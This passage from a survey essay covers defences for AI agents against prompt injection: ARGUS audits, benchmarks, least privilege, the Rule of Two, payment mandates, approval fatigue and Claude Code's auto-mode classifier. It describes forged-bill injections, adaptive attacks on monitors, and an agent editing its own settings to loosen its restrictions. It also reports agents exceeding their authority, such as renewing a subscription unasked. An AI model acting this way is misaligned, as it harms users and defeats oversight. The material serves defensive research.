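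The later paper also supports the claim that an action can't be judged by its content. One of the researchers went through all 45 attacker goals in AgentDojo and WASP, a test of web agents, and found a plausible innocent reason for each. For instance, a user would want to change the recipient of a regular payment after a utility company changed its billing details. This is a good argument against filters that look only at the action, but a weaker one against the tests themselves, because there the user had asked for something else.

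Both papers leave open how to carry out the checks. Siu and colleagues describe the checks as oracles, meaning ideal functions that specify what a defence would need to know. One oracle identifies which inputs the agent treated as instructions. They call this an unsolved problem in understanding how language models work, so a real defence has to approximate that oracle.

### How ARGUS audits a payment

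ARGUS, which Weng and colleagues built for context-dependent tasks, is one such approximation. It lets the agent read anything, but before each state-changing action it checks whether legitimate evidence supports the action. Suppose that the electricity bill is genuine except for an added note, which claims that a compliance policy requires a second payment to another account. The audit would go roughly like this:

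1. ARGUS starts a graph containing the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, and labels both benign. A language model also draws three limits from the request in ordinary language. For this request, one might be that the agent may only pay an electricity bill. The limits leave open what the user left open, such as the amount.
2. The agent opens the bill. ARGUS adds the reading step and the bill to the graph, with arrows showing that the request led to the reading and the reading led to the bill.
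3. A language model divides the bill into spans and labels each one benign or anomalous. The amount and the company's account number are benign, because they are what the user sent the agent to find. The note is anomalous, because nothing earlier in the graph shows that such a policy exists.
4. The agent proposes the second payment. A language model works backwards through the graph to find the evidence for each argument of the call, and traces the account number to the note.
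5. Another check asks whether the benign spans alone would support the payment. They don't, so ARGUS blocks it and returns a hint to verify the payee.
6. The agent tries again with the company's account number. The benign spans support this payment and it stays within the three limits, so ARGUS lets it through.

The checks on evidence and on limits catch different problems. The second payment might pass the check on limits as part of paying a bill, but no good evidence supports it. Another action might have good evidence and still go beyond what the user asked for.

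ARGUS leaves anomalous text in place because deleting it made the agent less useful in early trials. It also accepts values that the agent has worked out. If a bill gives the balance as January's charge plus a late fee, ARGUS lets the agent add them up, whereas ROPE would look for the total itself in a trusted text. In one test run, ARGUS let a landlord's notice determine an update that the user had asked for.

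Weng and colleagues call the audit causal, which is a strong claim. ARGUS draws an arrow to each action from everything in the model's input at the time, so the arrows show what could have influenced the action. It then uses a language model to judge which items did. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, notes that a record can help attribute an action to its sources but can't show what would have happened without them unless the run is replayed.

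### The AgentLure test

Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on their own benchmark, AgentLure. It has ten open tasks in each of four settings (banking, travel, office work and Slack) and pairs each task with eight types of attack, for a total of 320 cases. The attacks imitate the material around them and arrive by six routes, including documents, stored memory and messages from other agents. Four experienced users of agents wrote the cases, and two of the researchers checked them and sent 23 back for revision.

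The table compares ARGUS with some of the eight other defences tested. MELON runs the agent a second time on a masked input and compares the tool calls from the two runs.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Tokens used, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% | 1.00 |
| Delimiters | 34.7% | 92.5% | 40.6% | 0.96 |
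| Tool Filter | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% | 0.81 |
| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% | 2.88 |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% | 1.27 |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% | 1.24 |

ARGUS had the best combined score for security and utility. MELON stopped more attacks but failed far more of the user's tasks. Delimiters didn't help, which fits the idea that marking outside text does little when the task requires the agent to use it.

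The utility figures without an attack are less precise than they look, because they come from only 40 different tasks. The agent completed 35 of them (87.5%) with ARGUS, 37 with no defence and 32 with DRIFT. ARGUS prevented most of the thefts, but the agent finished the user's task in only about a third of attacked cases, slightly less often than with no defence.

### How far ARGUS depends on a model's judgement

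A language model makes every judgement in the audit. In these tests it was GPT-4o-mini, which also ran the agent. When Weng and colleagues removed the step that labels spans, attack success rose from 3.8% to 25.0%, close to the rate with no defence. Most of the protection therefore depends on a small model recognising that something is wrong with the attacker's text. Ma, Xiao and colleagues raised this objection to judging models in general, and using one model for both jobs makes it more serious, since a text that deceives the agent may deceive the auditor too. Weng and colleagues cite earlier work to show that the arrangement isn't circular, but the agent and the auditor could still miss the same attacks.

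The researchers tested ARGUS against attackers who knew how it worked. The people who had written the attacks saw ARGUS's instructions and the reasons for each refusal, then rewrote their texts to get past it. Attack success rose only to 5.9% overall, but for messages handed over by another agent it rose from 2.5% to 15.0%. Handover messages normally make claims about what the user wants, so a false one is hard to spot. The overall result is encouraging, but people wrote each new version by hand and tried the final one only once. An automated attacker with many attempts, like the one Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used, would be a harder test.

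ARGUS also fails on the forged bill. In one of the rewritten cases, a false invoice made the attacker's account the only one available, so the payment followed from the evidence. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that ARGUS checks whether an action follows from a document, not whether the document is authentic. They suggest adding signed records, checks with the issuer and comparisons with other records, which are kinds of verification that the impossibility theorem does not cover.

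A genuine document can also mislead an agent. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) studies agents that choose between products, where a competitor's web page may make claims about a rival. The page is a lawful source, the agent is supposed to weigh such evidence, and the user asked it to choose a product, so a defence that checks only these points misses the attack. The sign of the attack is that the competitor has no standing to make the claim, and none of the 12 defences examined in the paper checked for this. Contextual integrity can include this check because it considers the sender and the subject together, but when the agent was told who was speaking, it repeated the label and reasoned from the claim as before.

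### Settling the evidence in advance

*APEX* (2026) also accepts that outside content may legitimately influence an action, but it decides how before the agent reads any of that content. APEX uses the user's request to write a contract stating which actions the agent may take and where each detail may come from. For the electricity bill, the contract might allow one payment, with the payee and amount taken from the newest bill. Nothing the agent reads later can change the contract. APEX also plants unique markers in parts of the outside content that no legitimate step would use. If a marker appears in a proposed action, the agent must have used material that the task didn't call for.

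No attack succeeded against APEX on five of six benchmarks, and 0.56% succeeded on the sixth. But its guarantee depends on the contract capturing the request correctly and on a model choosing properly where several values would fit. The guarantee also excludes harm within what the user allowed, such as when an attacker controls the content of a thread the user asked the agent to answer. A forged bill seems to be another example, because under the contract, the payee comes from the bill.

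*Agent-Sentry* (2026), another defence that tracks where an agent's actions come from, excludes an even more ordinary situation from its scope. It does not cover ambiguous requests, and gives the example of a user who says "pay the bill" when there are several invoices.

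## Third view: limit what the agent can reach

The first two views focus on stopping an agent from paying a thief. Supporters of the third view expect this to happen occasionally, so they limit the damage with controls outside the model, such as a payment cap that the bank enforces regardless of what the agent has read. A cap works even if nobody can tell which bill is genuine. Other limits, such as a list of the tools an agent may use, require someone to know what the task involves, which may not be clear from an open-ended request.

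### The case for planning on failure

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, compare training a model to resist every attack with trying to write software that is always helpful and harmless. Decades of computer security suggest this isn't enough. Conventional systems rely instead on a small trusted part, which attackers can't influence, to check every request from the rest of the system. A language model fits that role badly because it applies a rule only with some probability. If it correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, attackers will look for the other 1%. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

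In his blog collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison also discusses some strong evidence against this view. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs attacked recent Claude models running in Claude Code's auto mode, which approves or blocks actions without asking the user. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. However, the attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and even if those were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 72 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation and still prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. That seems sensible even if models keep improving, because each failure could still do as much damage even if failures became rarer.

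OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, describes the harm a failure could do in three ways. The reachable surface is everything the agent can read, change or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible when the controls are working. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can produce before an independent decision is required.

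An agent with an inbox and a bank account can reach every email and the whole balance. If the bank caps each payment at $120 and holds any further payment that day for approval, a thief can take at most $120 a day unless someone approves more. The cap doesn't stop the agent from disclosing the emails.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this attack. Willison thinks external communication is usually the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful. But it is hard to block completely, because even loading an image or offering the user a link can send data out.

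Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have a person approve its actions, or pass some other reliable check.

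Property C covers more than Willison's version, which concerns only the ways data can leave. For example, an agent given only a forged bill and a payment tool may have no private data worth stealing, so it arguably falls outside the trifecta, but it can still pay the thief. Under Meta's rule the bank account is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties.

The table applies the rule to four common tasks. Meta worked through similar cases for email, travel bookings and coding, and the row for bills follows from the same definitions.

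| Task | A: untrusted input | B: sensitive access | C: changes or outside contact | One way down to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the inbox and reply | Emails from strangers | The inbox | Sending and deleting | Let the agent draft but not send or delete |
| Shop online | Product pages and reviews | Card, address, past orders | Placing the order | Confirm each order and restrict which web addresses the agent opens |
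| Pay bills | Bills that arrive by email | The inbox and bank account | The payment | Accept bills only from verified senders |
| Fix code | Public bug reports and packages | Private code and keys | Changing shared code, using the network | Filter what the agent reads by author |

All four tasks have all three properties when people delegate them in full. Each remedy also removes something the user probably wanted. For example, one of Meta's suggestions is to let an inbox agent read only mail from close friends, but that agent would never see the electricity bill.

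Meta allows an agent to change its combination of properties partway through a session. The agent might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files. This works for research tasks but not for paying a bill, because the agent has to read the inbox and the bill before it contacts the bank.

Meta says the rule also doesn't address some harms, including agents' own mistakes and false information in their answers. An agent limited to properties A and B could therefore still recommend an attacker's hotel, as agents sometimes did under ROPE. A person's approval may not help either, if they confirm without checking.

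### Sandboxes, caps, short-lived credentials and undo

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can use. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that is fixing a bug in a parser and finds instructions in the repository to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. Even if the agent obeys, the repository's rules block unsafe changes, network controls restrict where data can go, and the agent can propose a fix but not merge it. The attack may waste time without reaching the finished product.

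Real sandboxes have had gaps. Christodorescu and colleagues report that Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running one that tests network connections. An injection could make the agent leak secret keys through that command. Another coding agent, Amp, could edit its own settings file, so an injection could make it loosen its own restrictions. Willison reports that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, could contact only a short list of addresses, but an attacker could use one of them to receive stolen files. A single permitted command or address can be enough to leak data, and the agent must not be able to change its own limits.

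OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, blocks many outbound requests using fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. An injection can still distort an answer while the mode is on. OpenAI's head of security said the mode sacrifices some functionality and is meant for people at higher risk.

A user can set a spending cap without knowing anything about the agent's task. Willison recommends strict limits on any account whose credentials a coding agent can see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 1% chance each month of paying a thief. If the thief could take $5,000, the expected loss is $50 a month, and a monthly cap of $120 reduces it to $1.20. That is acceptable for one user, but a company with a million such users should be less comfortable, because their combined expected loss would be about $1.2 million a month.

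A credential is a password, key or token that lets an agent into a service. OpenAI advises against giving agents long-lived credentials. In its scheme, each task has a token tied to the user who requested the task and the program running the agent. The agent's software exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that allows one kind of action on one service. The software keeps that credential out of the text the model reads, and anyone who steals it has little time to use it. In an emergency, the security team must both stop the agent and revoke its credentials, because a stopped task can leave a valid token behind, and revoking a token doesn't halt work already under way.

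Being able to undo an agent's actions reduces harm afterwards. An agent can move emails to a bin instead of deleting them, and a bank could hold the first payment to any new payee for a day. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that irreversible tasks, such as making a trade or sending an email, need stricter controls than reversible ones, such as drafting. Undo doesn't work for stolen secrets, because the thief has already read them.

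### Least privilege when the request is open

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions it needs. On an Android phone, an app's developer chooses the permissions from a fixed list, and others can examine the code to see whether the app needs them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that neither step works for agents. No developer chooses permissions for the task, because the task is a sentence the user has just typed. There is also no fixed program to examine, because the model can behave like many different programs.

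In their example, a user asks the agent to comment on a numbered issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The right policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The safe way to set new permissions is to erase what the agent has read and work only from the new request, but this loses useful context. Keeping the context means choosing permissions while untrusted text is present. If the issue depends on another one, a helpful agent would read both, although the user mentioned only one.

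Open requests make it harder to set permissions. For a parameter-open request such as the electricity bill, someone can often work out which tools the agent will need but not the values. For an action-open request such as a to-do list, even the tools are unknown until the agent opens the list. The permissions must then either cover anything that might be on the list, which defeats their purpose, or expand as the agent reads, which gives whoever wrote the list some control over them.

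An agent can also stay within correctly set permissions and still do something the user may not want. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but a renewal is a legal commitment that nobody asked it to make.

Agents that use a web browser are harder to restrict, because permission to click doesn't limit what the click does. A sandbox called ceLLMate therefore checks the messages the browser sends to the website, which show more clearly what the agent is trying to do. Someone still has to decide which messages to allow for each task.

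Christodorescu and colleagues suggest building policy assistants, models that would talk to the user to fill gaps in a request or decide when to show a permission screen. They also want policies written in a form that lets software compare them and calculate whether a new one widens the agent's powers, much as Progent does. These ideas seem more promising for choosing tools than for checking an unfamiliar account number.

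### Recording the user's limits

A user can state some limits even when the request is open-ended, and the services the agent contacts can enforce those limits if they have a trustworthy record of them. Existing login standards don't quite provide that record. They assume predictable software and a single authenticated party, either a person or a machine, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. In 2025, South and colleagues proposed authenticated delegation, which extends two of these standards, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, with a signed token. The token links a particular user to a particular agent and states what the agent may do, so a bank could distinguish the agent's request from the user's own. How much the token restricts the agent depends on the limits someone writes into it.

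Payment mandates apply the same idea to purchases. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is the current text of a protocol that Google began, and it covers buyers who are absent when the payment goes through:

1. The agent works out what the user wants and drafts an *open* mandate, which lists limits on the purchase.
2. A trusted screen, which must run on ordinary code and not a language model, shows the limits to the user for approval. The signed mandate names the agent's cryptographic key, so that other agents can't use it, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
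3. The user leaves. When the agent finds something suitable, the merchant signs a description of the order and the agent signs a *closed* mandate for that exact order.
4. The merchant and the payment provider use ordinary code to check the order against the limits, and refuse it if it breaks one.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. A merchant that can't tell whether an order meets the limits can bring the user back to approve it.

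AP2 defines limits that would suit an electricity bill fairly well. The values here are invented:

| Limit | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed payee | The electricity company | Rejects a payment to the thief |
| Amount range | Up to $120 | Accepts $84.20 and rejects $842 |
| Recurrence | Monthly, at most 12 times | Rejects a second payment in the same month |
| Budget | $1,200 in total | Rejects any payment that would take the total above $1,200 |

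A payment can go through only if it and all earlier payments total no more than the budget. Without the payee limit, a thief could collect up to $120 a month until the budget ran out. If the payment provider identifies the company correctly, the limit prevents this, and the worst remaining case is that the company itself overcharges.

This is probably the best protection so far against the forged bill, but it applies to a narrow range of payments. As with capabilities, the user has to know the payee in advance, which rules out most first bills from new suppliers. The supplier also has to take part, and according to the documentation, the first version supports cards, with bank transfers to follow. The agent also drafts the limits, and AP2 doesn't specify how the agent should work out what the user wants. If the agent has already read a forged bill, it could put the thief's name in the mandate,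 and the user would have to notice the name on the trusted screen.

### When one agent hands work to another

An agent may pass part of a task to a second agent, which may pass part of that to a third. Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility, and not merely a way of dividing work. For security, the authority should shrink at each step. If *S_k* is the set of actions that the *k*-th agent in the chain can take, then

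*S*_{*k*+1} ⊆ *S_k*,

and the later set should be as small as the subtask allows. The user's main agent might give a second agent the electricity bill and no tools, much as CaMeL does with its quarantined model, so that an injection in the bill couldn't make the second agent forward the inbox.

The simplest mistake is to give the second agent a copy of the first one's credentials, which gives it all the same access. But authority can also grow when every agent follows the formula. If a main agent with a $100 budget gives two helpers $100 each, neither helper can spend more than the main agent could, but together they can spend $200. The helpers' budgets must total no more than $100. Similarly, one agent might read strangers' emails and private files while another sends messages. Each has only some of Meta's three properties, but together they have all three if the first can pass text to the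 second. OpenAI therefore recommends testing combinations of tools as well as individual ones.

A handover can also hide how much the original request left unspecified. Suppose the main agent reads a forged bill and tells a payment agent to send $84.20 to the account listed on it. The payment agent receives what looks like a fully specified request from a trusted agent, with no sign that a stranger supplied the account number. ARGUS also had trouble with handover messages, perhaps partly for this reason. The message would need to record where each value came from, as labels do within CaMeL.

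Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from the study of organisations, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without question. They argue that current models comply with anything that doesn't break a firm rule, so a small misunderstanding at the start can pass unchallenged down a long chain of agents. An agent might also leave out details because it wrongly assumes the next one knows them. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person to verify them, even when each request looks harmless by itself, which fixed permissions can't do.

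AP2 doesn't yet help here. Its designers think one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but they leave this out of the current version.

### Whether the limits defeat the purpose

People use agents partly to avoid specifying everything, and Christodorescu and colleagues call this a highly desirable feature. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that restricting an agent's scope may make it less usable. It describes adaptive least privilege as an open research problem. Under this approach, an agent receives each permission only when a task needs it and loses it immediately afterwards. In the Forum's example, an agent updates a calendar from the inbox every day. If its permission expires after each update, someone has to renew it daily, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the job. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards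 tools with less oversight.

Supporters answer that limits can apply mainly to the effects of an agent's actions. The agent can read widely and prepare any action, as long as something independent of it controls the few with serious or permanent consequences. OpenAI recommends starting with a clearly defined purpose and giving the agent more freedom as evidence builds that the limits work. If a legitimate task outgrows its scope, the agent should pause and request a time-limited extension of that scope.

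Limiting what the agent can reach works well for programming, where a proposed change can wait for review. It works less well for payments. A spending cap can prevent very large losses, but to be useful it has to be higher than an ordinary bill, so a thief can still request an ordinary amount, such as $84.20. Lowering the cap soon blocks legitimate payments, such as a $135 winter bill under a $120 limit.

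### Official and industry guidance

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief recommends limits on tools and actions that nothing in the agent's context can override, alongside trained models and classifiers that catch some attacks earlier. It advises developers not to rely on detection alone. It presents the Rule of Two as one possible measure for riskier uses, not as a requirement for every agent.

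Government advice, such as David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is similar. The Forum warns that permission controls depend on how carefully people implement them, and that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, guarantees little by itself. It cites guidance on the protocol that the US National Security Agency published in May 2026.

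OpenAI's guide followed in August. It tells companies to list their agents, recording what each can reach and who is responsible for it, and to practise responding to incidents before giving agents broad autonomy. It also says companies should never rely only on a model's advice to prevent an action that must not happen automatically.

Standards for payments are less settled. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, formed one working group on how users authorise agents and assigned another to develop payment rules. The payments group will build on AP2 and on Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent, a record of the actions a user has approved. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that AP2's version number still marks it as a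 pre-release. Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* reports that EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for payment cards, has its own framework for agents and invited comments until 30 September.

Most of this guidance assumes a company with staff who can write policies and watch logs. The Forum also holds users partly responsible, since they decide which accounts to connect, and wants them to know how to manage the risks. But someone who connects an inbox and a bank account at home has no security team. Willison warns that vendors can't protect users who combine tools themselves, and his only advice to those users is to avoid the trifecta altogether. For most of the tasks in the table, that means not delegating the whole job.

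## Fourth view: return open decisions to the user

Supporters of the fourth view want the agent to return to the user any decision the request left open, instead of settling it from something it has read. A spending cap doesn't distinguish an honest $84.20 bill from a forged one, and the agent may not be able to either. The user sometimes can, because they may remember last month's amount or have the supplier's contract. They also know better than anyone what they meant.

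### Two ways of asking

An agent can ask a clarifying question before it acts, or the program around it can show an approval prompt before each risky step. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when agents check with their users, separates asking for a missing fact from asking for permission. An agent that finds two files with the same name needs to know which one the user meant. Even if it knows every fact, it may still need permission before permanently deleting a file.

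Suppose the newest electricity bill in the inbox is a forgery. An agent might tell the user that it has never paid the account listed on the bill and ask which account the company uses. If the user checks the contract, they will give the agent the correct number, but if they copy the number from the forged bill, the money will go to the thief.

With an approval prompt, the agent prepares the payment and asks the user whether to send $84.20 to a certain account. The amount and the company's name look right, so most people would probably approve it. A fuller prompt might add that the account number appears only in today's attachment and differs from the one the user paid in October. Both details require evidence from outside the bill.

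The service that receives an agent's call can decide when to ask the user, instead of leaving that decision to the agent. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes that the service compare each call with the user's task and open a permission dialog if the task doesn't cover the call. A payment to someone the user never named would trigger the dialog even if a prompt injection had convinced the agent that it didn't need to ask.

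Some evidence suggests that asking the user helps. Pochampally summarises AuthorizationBench, which has 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents overstepped in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and those that asked the user first overstepped less often. This is only an association, since a cautious model might both ask more and overstep less.

### Approval fatigue

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with an earlier figure of 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented rate). The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is better evidence of how carefully they review. People reject plans for many reasons besides danger,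 but they do seem to read them.

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering many prompts, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic measured it in a study described below, in which testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this large drop may be because testers who get through 50 prompts differ from those who don't.

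Many users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Full auto-approval has grown among experienced users, which may reflect a shift from approving steps to watching the work. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

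A prompt can also fail because it doesn't tell the reader enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. (Some reports had both problems.)

People miss threats even when they are looking for them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Over about 409,000 decisions, the average player missed a third of the threats. The threat players missed most often was a command with a familiar name that ran a script sending data to an outside server. Although the script was visible in the log just above the prompt, 64.7% of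 players approved the command. Players also blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time. About a third of the commands in the game were threats, far more than in ordinary work, so these rates don't apply to real use.

### How auto mode reviews actions

Anthropic's response to approval fatigue was to give most of the reviewing to a model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

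1. A probe scans what the tools return. If some text looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning before the agent reads it.
2. Reading files and editing files inside the project folder go ahead without review, as do actions the user has allowed through a narrow rule.
3. For every other action, a classifier makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick judgement is to block, the classifier looks at the same material again, reasons about it at length, and decides.
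5. A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

The classifier is itself a language model, but it receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier's decision, and withholds the tools' results because they can contain hostile text.

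Anthropic instructs auto mode's classifier to treat everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name, which auto mode should block. An agent that takes a payee from a bill is also making its own choice, so a strict classifier would block that payment too. But because the classifier doesn't receive the bill, it couldn't tell whether the agent had read the account number there or made it up, and it would block both honest and forged payments.

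Anthropic published error rates for the quick filter alone and for the two steps together:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second step removes nearly all the false alarms but increases the number of misses. The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to the action. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

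This difficulty arises with any open request and grows as requests become more open. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that made the goal clear but left the target or the acceptable risk unstated. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because 36.8% of all state-changing actions were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier doesn't review. Among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues chose these requests to be hard and say the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They ran the test in the spring, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

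### The comparison that made it the default

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with manual review. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%).

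Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers refused six that auto mode had allowed. So if both had reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. On this evidence, adding an ordinary human reviewer to the classifier would stop almost no additional commands.

Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product and presents longer uninterrupted work as one of auto mode's benefits, so someone else needs to confirm the result. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands they refused, so it is hard to say how well they could tell safe commands from dangerous ones. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier with a list of dangerous things to block. Such a list is less useful for catching a payment to the wrong account, which looks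 like any other payment.

Two other results support the same conclusion. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The safety lab Apollo Research also attacked the classifier, which missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

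Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve each action, but points to the 11% of dangerous commands it let through. He also doubts that any version could stop a malicious software package disguised as a routine part of running a project's tests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives two examples of a related weakness. In one, auto mode allowed a deployment command that matched the user's request, but the tool behind it also overwrote the source code. In the other, a database update also deleted three tables.

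Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans in mid-August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November, except for customers under US health privacy rules. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Prompts that tell the user more

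The testers' 13.6% may be due as much to the prompts as to the people. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases, with each action described in plain language. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven, while people who saw only the actions that a model passed on to them blocked 53.9%.

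A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of consequence, such as spending money. This group blocked the least, about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the extra actions.

Yan counts those approvals as failures because the task didn't call for the actions. On the fourth view, though, a user who approves a lounge pass has authorised it, and some users may have wanted one. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. The figures therefore include both inattentive users and users who changed their minds about what to delegate, which they are entitled to do.

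Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* by stating the user's limits in advance. In one scenario, the user lets the agent send only summary totals to an auditor. An injection leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and nothing in the request shows what the file contains.

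They gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt, and each person decided on six safe and six unsafe requests:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
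| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last prompt quotes the user's original limit, shows the exact action, states in one sentence what the action would do given the earlier steps, and links that sentence to the evidence. For the electricity bill, the sentence might read, "This payment would go to an account found only in an unsigned attachment."

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising them brought a smaller, uncertain gain of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The better prompts also took about twice as long to read as the short description. That is fine for 12 decisions, but few people would keep it up for hundreds, so these prompts make sense mainly for rare and serious actions.

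Ordinary software has to write such a prompt from its own records. If the agent writes it, an injection that deceives the agent can also deceive the user. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, only 2.7% identified deception by a compromised agent, although 75.3% felt confident that they could perceive the risks of AI. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people used an agent for programming tasks and were often highly confident even when they missed defects that produced no visible error.

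### ASPI's test of clarifying questions

A question makes the user think about one missing detail, so it may hold their attention better than a stream of prompts. But the answer is also new text for the agent to read. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could exploit this.

They built 728 scenarios from AgentDojo's tasks and attacker goals: 407 in the office suite, 130 in banking, 97 in Slack and 94 in travel. Each scenario has two versions. In the first, the request is complete and the attacker's text is in a tool's output, as in the older tests. In the second, the request lacks one detail that only the user can supply, so the agent has to ask. For example, a request to update next month's rent payment omits the word "rent". Another language model plays the user and supplies the missing detail. In the attacked cases, it also includes the attacker's instruction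 in the same reply.

The table gives attack success rates for all ten models. The last two columns cover only the cases where the agent asked its question.

| Model | How often it asked | Complete request, attack in a tool result | After asking, attack in a tool result | After asking, attack in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.6% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.9% |
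| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% |
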